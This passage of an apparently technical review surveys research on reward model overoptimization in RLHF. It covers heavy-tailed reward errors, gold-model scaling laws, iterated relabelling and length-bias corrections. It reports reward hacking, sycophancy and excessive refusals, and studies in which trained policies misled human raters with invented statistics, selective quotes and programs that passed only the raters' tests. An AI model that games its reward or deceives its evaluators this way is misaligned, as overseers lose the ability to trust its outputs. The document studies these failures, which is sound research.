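The judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it scored the correct one higher 95.6% of the time. Throughout training, the average probability of correctness it assigned stayed 4 to 6 points below the true share of correct answers. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key. Its answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but training on the key produced the same growth, so the extra length did not come from fooling the judge.

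The judge was less reliable on harder problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy had mostly failed before training, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training, so the policy did not learn to get more wrong answers accepted. The overconfidence probably came from calibrating the judge on problems of mixed difficulty.

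This shows that a judge does not always fail as the policy's answers move away from the judge's training data. But math is a favorable case because its problems have checkable answers, so "correct" has a precise meaning and a friendlier tone cannot make a wrong answer right. The standard for judging helpfulness or taste is vaguer.

The run was also short, and the judge was much larger than the policy. Rentschler and Roberts's math evaluator worked well at first and failed only after much longer training. Calibration may not explain the stability. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a second judge that took its probabilities directly from the same 27-billion-parameter model's next-token predictions. This judge underestimated the policy by more, 9 to 13 points, but didn't come to overestimate the policy during training.

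### When reward errors have heavy tails

Average accuracy can hide very rare errors, whose harm depends partly on their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when there is no practical limit on how large the errors can be. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Their result depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The reward is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential:

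$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,q(t) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives responses scoring above $t$ with probability $c/t$. Those responses contribute at least $t \times c/t = c$ to the mean reward. When $t$ is large, the KL cost is about

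$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)} \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{q(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ increases, while the gain in reward remains at least $c$, however large we choose $c$ to be.

For example, suppose $q(t) = 1/t^2$, $c = 5$ and $t$ is one million. The new policy gives the extreme responses five times in a million instead of once in a trillion. Those responses score two million on average, so the mean reward rises by about 10, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001 nats. With a light tail such as $q(t) = e^{-t}$, $\log(1/q(t))$ is $t$, and the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches 10 nats as $t$ grows. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its mean.

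This second result also shows why quality does not improve when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average quality, even if those errors make its reward enormous. Such a policy would also be hard to detect, since in the example all but a few responses in a million come from the reference policy's ordinary behavior.

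Kwa and colleagues show that the problem also arises without KL divergence, when a response is chosen at random from all those that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, then as the threshold rises, average quality returns to what it was without selection. The highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, so they carry almost no information about quality.

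These theorems show that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Light tails rule out unlimited reward at negligible KL divergence, but they don't rule out overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if quality has no upper bound, quality and error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. For example, a bonus for padding goes to answers that say less. In the earlier calculation with one rare exploit, the reward never exceeded 20, so its tail was as light as possible, but the exploit still took over once the penalty was weak enough.

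To see which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two public reward models, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for the Llama responses and the smaller model's scores for the random strings were roughly normal, which means they had light tails. The larger model's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. If rewards are light-tailed, their errors very likely are too. But a sample of 16,000 has less than a 2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million response, so it provides little evidence about the far tail.

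### Does ordinary training reach meaningless text?

For that reason, Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token strings that the larger reward model scored highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average response. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, or roughly −10 nats per token, making it almost as improbable as a string of randomly picked tokens. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. Best-of-N sampling reaches the same KL divergence at an N of about 1.7 million, and would gain far more reward.

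*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers. But text does not score highly just because it is unusual. On one of these reward models, random strings averaged −3.4, compared with 17.5 for answers written by GPT-5. So most text far from the preference data is useless to an optimizer, and the high-scoring exceptions are hard to find by chance.

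A weak KL penalty would not necessarily keep a policy away from meaningless strings. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty for switching entirely to a string with a log-probability of −1,340 under the reference policy is only about 1.3 points of reward. The main obstacle is that training can reinforce only what the policy samples, and no run would sample such a string from the reference policy. A policy could approach meaningless text gradually, but the intermediate steps would generally have to increase the reward too.

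The training runs described so far mostly ended in readable text, usually with stock phrases, extra length or extra formatting. Even the one-sentence answer that earned a perfect score in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment was ordinary English. Many solutions begin with a sentence like that, but very few of the solutions used to train the reward model can have stopped after it.

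## Does more or fresher preference data stop the drift?

Collecting the missing data can test the sparse-data explanation. If a reward model overrates some responses because raters never compared any like them, more labels should help, and labels on the policy's current responses should help most. If the raters prefer the overrated responses, new labels will contain the same mistake.

To keep these cases apart, let $h(x,y)$ be the score that would reproduce the raters' choices exactly. The reward model's error then has two parts:

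$$\hat r - u = (\hat r - h) + (h - u)$$

More preference data can reduce the reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but not the raters' own errors in judging quality.

### A simulation with a gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a method Coste and colleagues later adopted. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and was originally built by OpenAI for InstructGPT. They labeled pairs of the policy's responses by always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used up to 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

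The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas described the gold score well. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but β is the KL weight here.)

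The square root follows from the optimal-policy formula. Under weak pressure, the mean learned reward rises by $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$, at a cost of about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/2\beta^2$ nats. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and true quality changes by roughly

$$\Delta_u \approx \mathrm{corr}(u, r)\,\sigma_u\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of quality among the reference policy's responses. The early gain thus depends on how well the learned reward tracks quality on ordinary responses. The term with $b$ describes how the gain falls short of that as the policy moves further away.

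Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, halfway to the point where it falls back to its starting value. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, this peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the score returns to its starting value at about 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score accurately. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

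### What moved the peak

With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, training it on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same data instead of one did not change the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

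But a larger reward model also helped when the number of labels stayed at 90,000. Its $b$ was smaller under both methods, so the decline was slower. How much error a policy can exploit therefore depends on the reward model's size as well as the amount of data.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

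The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so stopping training early would have worked as well. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They also considered whether random noise in the proxy could explain the decline. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy score brings an average gain of

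$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

in gold score. This is less than 1 but never negative, so such noise makes the proxy too optimistic without ever making the policy worse. The decline needs another cause. Extrapolation, which the researchers suspected, is plausible here because the labelled responses came from the policy before optimization, so a large KL divergence really does mean that the policy has moved away from them.

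### What a gold model hides

The gold model both supplies the labels and defines quality, so $h = u$ and the second part of the error is zero by construction. If the gold model had learned from its own human raters to reward padding or false confidence, either would have counted as quality.

Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They add that real reward models may be too similar to each other for the simulation's results to apply. The gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, and the gold score would not fall if a policy exploited an error they shared from pretraining.

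The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain this as a way to imitate human preferences too complex for any reward model to capture. The size difference makes the first part of the error more realistic but doesn't affect the second. So gold-model experiments, including those on ensembles, can show that more data brings a reward model closer to its raters, but not how much of the drift in a real assistant would disappear.

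### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to query on unfamiliar responses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with other functions of the same implicit reward. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

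Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about equally well, so this is weak support for the exact formula.

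Many of the runs with a weak KL constraint did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Every pair is new during a first pass, so the decline did not come from memorizing repeated examples. Each batch added information about what raters prefer but also moved the policy further from the reference policy, and after the first quarter the harm outweighed the benefit. More labels on old responses did not prevent the decline.

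The training statistics were of little use for predicting overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate. Adding Park and colleagues' length term to the loss changed the curve, but the policy still overoptimized, so length was not the whole problem.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference labels that many different policies can fit equally well. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often. One rater prefers A, another prefers B, and nobody has judged C. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B reaches this minimum, and so does one that almost always answers C and gives A and B rarely but equally often.

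In a small artificial problem with a single labelled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither half of the pair and made the labelled sequences less likely. This is a clear case of harm from missing data. The paper does not show that the summaries deteriorated for the same reason, and GPT-4 could also have marked them down for exaggerating a feature that the raters had slightly preferred.

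### Labels on the policy's own responses

Bai and colleagues first tested how far a reward model's scores depend on the particular human labels it was trained on. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a separate reward model on each, and optimized a policy against the first model. The second model's scores agreed with the first's early in training but later fell behind, so some of the apparent progress was specific to one half of the data. The gap was smaller for larger reward models, which went up to 52 billion parameters. Both halves came from the same raters, so this test, like an ensemble, does not detect errors that the models share.

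The reward models were also less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. The team blamed a shortage of such pairs, though it noted that good responses are also harder to tell apart. To collect more, it deployed its best policies for crowdworkers to talk to, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. It repeated this roughly weekly for five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, the team deployed several versions at once.

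To see whether fresh labels are more useful than old ones, the team compared two datasets of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from the original model. The other had about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses picked by best-of-N, and 15,000 from the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset. Since the number of labels and training settings were the same, the advantage had to come from what the labels covered or how good they were.

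Other differences between the two runs may explain part of the improvement. Bai and colleagues note that their crowdworkers probably got better during the project, which would have improved the newer labels. The two runs also used different prompts for reinforcement learning, because each took some of them from its own comparisons. Even so, this is the best direct evidence with human raters that labels on recent responses reduce the reward model's error.

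The updates did not make the scores reliable. Crowdworkers' preference for later versions of the policy grew more slowly than the final reward model predicted. A large part of the shortfall arose because the policy added one reply to a dialogue that other models had produced during training, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. When the team used the reward model to score those conversations instead, its predictions came closer to the crowdworkers' choices. The preference data has to cover the situations in which a policy will be used as well as the responses it gives.

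Some gaps in preference data come from the question raters are asked. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two replies, and the dialogue continued from that reply. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Collecting more labels this way would not have filled that gap. The team proposed asking for the best reply instead, and in the meantime trained on a larger share of ordinary requests. This partly corrected the policy's tendency to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

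### Why the gains shrink

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated relabelling could achieve. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and distances add up. Then

$$R(d) = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,\big(a - b\log d + b\log k\big)$$

Relabelling adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. This offsets the decline described by $b$ but doesn't change $a$, which reflects errors already present on ordinary responses. If every round stopped at its peak, four rounds would gain four times as much as one. The researchers did not expect the gain to keep growing indefinitely.

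In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and proxy reward models with 70 million. Each round added labels on the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

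In the experiment, fresh labels helped even when their number did not increase. Some runs trained each reward model only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, so every round used the same number of labels. By the fourth round, their policies did much better than those of the first. Past about 200 nats, the first-round policies' gold scores had collapsed below zero, while the later policies' scores stayed positive.

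Keeping the labels from every round worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, those reward models had four times as much data. The first round may also have been unusually poor because it used only 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do much better than guessing, although the models and prompts differ. A developer who starts with hundreds of thousands of comparisons would probably see a smaller improvement.

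A better reward model did not always fix a policy that had already overoptimized. Restarting from the reference policy each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policies' responses becoming less varied, which leaves a corrected reward few better answers to reinforce. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but it could not recover the worst runs.

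The process would end if retraining stopped changing the reward model. Write $\mathcal D(\phi)$ for the labelled responses that result from optimizing a policy against a reward model with parameters $\phi$. A reward model is stable if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. In words, it already fits the labels on the responses that it causes the policy to produce. Wolf and colleagues point out that the known proof of convergence to such a point requires small changes in the reward to cause small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning offers no such assurance, since a slight change in reward can tip a policy from one kind of answer to another.

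Even a stable reward model would only agree with its raters about the policy's responses. It would no longer mispredict the raters' judgments of those responses, but any errors in the judgments themselves would remain.

### Updating the reward model during training

Collecting human labels every few weeks is slow, so several methods from 2026 adjust the reward during reinforcement learning. *EvoRS* (2026) argues for doing so because a reward that is accurate on a fixed test set may no longer distinguish between the responses a policy gives later in training, especially responses to the same prompt.

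Most of these methods collect no new human judgments. Huang and colleagues compared their own method, which feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model, with two simpler ones. The first trains the reward model further on existing preference pairs. The second updates only the reward model's final scoring layer during reinforcement learning, treating the highest-scored response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scored as rejected. The table gives win rates for a Llama 3 8B policy on general instructions and for a smaller model on Reddit summaries. For the Llama policy, it also gives the average answer length in characters.

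| Reward model | Win rate, instructions | Length, instructions | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.6% | 1,899 | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 30.2% | 2,186 | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing pairs | 32.2% | 2,172 | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.8% | 2,150 | 66.9% |
| Updated with the policy's hidden states | 38.2% | 2,011 | 81.6% |

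The two simpler methods slightly improved results on instructions but worsened them on summaries. The scoring-layer update's results are unsurprising because self-labelled pairs tend to reinforce existing mistakes.

The hidden-state method did better on both tasks, and its answers to instructions grew by 112 characters during training instead of 287. This reduction in drift is real, but it doesn't seem to come mainly from the self-labelled pairs. Training without the preference loss on those pairs, and with only a term that sharpens the differences between scores, still gave a win rate of 35.7% on instructions. The policy also moved further from the reference policy in KL divergence than it did with the fixed reward model, so limiting its movement can't explain the improvement.

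*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also has the reward model learn from the policy's responses without human labels. The method compares each score with an estimate of the expected reward, discards ambiguous cases, and sorts the rest into positive and negative examples. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is cautious about such methods, citing evidence that rewards a model generates entirely for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and concludes that human preference data is still necessary. Updating the two models together keeps the reward model current, but they can also settle into a new kind of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

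Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, periodically has a language model read the policy's responses during training and write penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model appears to encourage. A judge applies these penalties to every new response. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better results on outside benchmarks than using the reward model alone. Without the penalties, some habits spread even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

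The method still produced gains after the team retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, so training on known exploits evidently did not make the reward model safe to optimize without supervision. The penalties are also limited to habits that the language model detects and classifies as undesirable.

### When raters approve wrong answers

Human raters can also miss problems. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a policy's answers before and after training, on two tasks with known correct answers. In one task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

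For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had seen that people tested programs with a few simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced the output. Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but it changed the raters' verdicts:

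| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row uses only cases that both the original and the trained policy got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain its result. The raters didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes for both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

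The trained policies' wrong answers were harder to catch. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used convincing-looking invented statistics or selective quotations. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but typically failed the rater's first test.

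This effect depends on what reinforcement learning rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the policies gave more correct answers, and the raters' false approvals rose much less. The original reward was responsible, and for programming it already matched human judgment closely. Its correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters, so imitating the raters better could hardly have improved it. Most of the error came from differences between the raters' verdicts and the truth.

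If a developer collected fresh labels from the same people on the responses of the reading policy trained with the task-specific reward, the new reward model would probably learn from labels that were wrong more often than right, since 58.5% of these people's judgments of that policy were wrong. The study counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of these errors reflect uncertainty rather than a firm wrong judgment. No one has run this next round of training, and people might do better when comparing two answers than when judging one. Still, it is hard to see how labels like these could teach a reward model to penalize a convincing wrong answer.

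Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers made a similar but simpler mistake. They often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. The crowdworkers also judged the final comparison between old and fresh data, so an increase in broken links could have counted in favor of the fresh data.

Fresher data can even speed up the drift when the labels are biased. This may have happened when Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO produced more formatting than offline DPO.

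More labels can help with such errors only once raters have better information. In the reading task, the correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. *RLHS* gave its evaluators better information by showing them simulated outcomes. Extra time and information about outcomes both reduce the difference between $h$ and $u$, which collecting more hurried judgments would not do, however many there were.

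## What happens when one bias is corrected?

More labels cannot remove a bias that the raters share, but a developer who knows about the bias can correct the reward directly, for example by subtracting a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues show that the policy can start to drift in a different way after such a correction, because features of responses tend to occur together. They call this reward bias substitution. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers, where training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

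### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth's team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. After 600 training steps, they tested the policies on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). For the trivia, the policy generated free-form answers, each with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. They measured sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when the user questioned them.

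| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| Correct answers given up | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The length penalties shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But under the stronger penalty, the policy stated slightly more confidence and got far fewer trivia questions right. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the original model was already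 too sycophantic for the rate to rise much, but at 65% it could still have risen considerably.

Lower accuracy accounts for most of the result that the paper describes as overconfidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 of those points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Sounding more certain does not make an answer wrong, so the loss of accuracy needs its own explanation, which the experiment does not provide. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

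Training without a length penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer. At $\lambda = 4$, length returned almost to its original level, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the noise, though four seeds could easily miss a small effect. The clear harm appeared at $\lambda = 8$, where the policy wrote shorter answers than it had before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of rewarding brevity than about the effects of removing a reward for length.

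In an experiment summarized in the same paper, Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to PPO training of three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. But they showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused them.

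### Two correlated features

A simple case shows how correcting one feature can move another. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed among the reference policy's answers, with a correlation of $\rho$, and measure both in standard deviations. The reward gives $a$ points for each standard deviation of length and $b$ for each standard deviation of confidence. The optimal policy then changes the two averages by

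$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{a + \rho b}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}$$

Hedging takes up space, so longer answers may be less confident. Let $\rho = -0.5$, $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. Length rises by 0.75 standard deviations, but confidence doesn't change because the reward for length favors hedged answers and exactly offsets the reward for confidence. If $a$ is then set to 0 to remove the reward for length, length falls slightly below its original average and confidence rises by half a standard deviation. The reward model overvalued confidence in both cases, but the reward for length hid the effect in the first policy.

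The correction changes confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$, which does not depend on $b$, so in this model confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model did not reward it. The paper's description of the pressure as "redirected" is therefore slightly misleading. The researchers attribute their result partly to reward models' known tendency to score confident wording higher. But a policy trained to use fewer tokens may drop "I'm not entirely sure, but" even if the phrase has no effect on the reward model's score. Training with only the length and KL penalties would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run that test.

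Agreement with the user can also vary with length. Lamparth's team analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. This is plausible because criticism usually needs more explanation than approval. A length penalty could therefore favor answers that endorse the user's behavior.

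The association is modest, though, and comes from comparing existing answers rather than changing their length. Endorsing answers were shorter on average for six of the eight models. When the models gave separate one-word verdicts on the same posts, verdicts in the poster's favor were not reliably related to the length of the open-ended answers.

Other evidence links sycophancy to longer answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies to exploit a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that their policies trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. By the covariance rule, a length penalty could raise or lower a policy's sycophancy, depending on whether its sycophantic answers tend to be shorter or longer than its other answers.

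### What a benchmark cannot show

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, which the paper calls the audit distribution. This set might be a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, or a sample on which they measure the correlation between reward and length. The check can show that the correction removed the bias on those responses, but not what a policy will do when trained on the corrected reward.

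The paper proves this with an example, which the table below adapts. The reward gives one point per standard deviation for each of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes the credit for length. In the audit responses, the three features are unrelated. In the reference policy's answers, length can have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with quality, and of 0 or −0.5 with confidence. With $\beta = 1$, the correction has these effects, in standard deviations:

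| Longer reference answers are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| Worse, less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| Better, less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Displaced bias |
| Better, equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses and both versions of the reward are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is also the same. Neither knowing the true quality of every audit response nor adding more test pairs to the benchmark would help tell the cases apart, because they differ only in the answers of the policy the developer is about to train.

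The result has an exception when the audit responses come from the reference policy and the developer knows $\beta$. The developer can then use the optimal-policy formula to predict the outcome, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to forecast drift. The method works poorly when the optimized policy concentrates on answers that are rare in the sample.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. Corrections usually change how widely the scores vary, so a policy may drift more or less than before for this reason alone.

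A developer can distinguish the four outcomes by optimizing one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then comparing the policies' quality and other features. The paper proves in a second theorem that this comparison is sufficient, which is nearly true by definition because the paper defines the outcomes by these differences. In practice, it is hard to get a trustworthy measure of quality and to decide which other features to track.

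If quality falls, testing weaker versions of the correction can help explain why. An improvement at half strength would mean the full correction was too strong. If no strength improves quality, the feature probably carried useful information. In the length-penalty runs, neither strength raised trivia accuracy.

In a 2025 experiment that the paper summarizes, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Benchmarks can still help people choose a reward model, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

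### Two corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth's team also re-tested two published corrections for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it from the scores. Fein and colleagues use a linear probe to find the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, then remove that direction.

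Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without each correction. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers. The table shows results on AlpacaEval's general instructions. The correlations are between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The win rates compare answers picked with the correction to those picked without it, adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

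| Reward model | Original correlation | After curve | After probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

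Subtracting the curve lowered the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the subtraction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favored longer or shorter answers.

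Correcting for length can penalize longer answers unfairly, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose a request for an essay gets long answers with high scores, and a request for a date gets short answers with low scores. Reward then rises with length across the two prompts, even if length and reward are unrelated within each prompt. Subtracting the overall trend would penalize the longer essays even though their length didn't raise their scores.

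On grade-school math problems, the curve had the opposite effect. All four newer models came to favor longer answers to the same problem, and this bias was stronger than their earlier length bias in either direction. This may be because harder problems produced longer answers with lower scores, so subtracting the overall trend rewarded length. The share of correct answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI's model and changed by less than a percentage point with the others.

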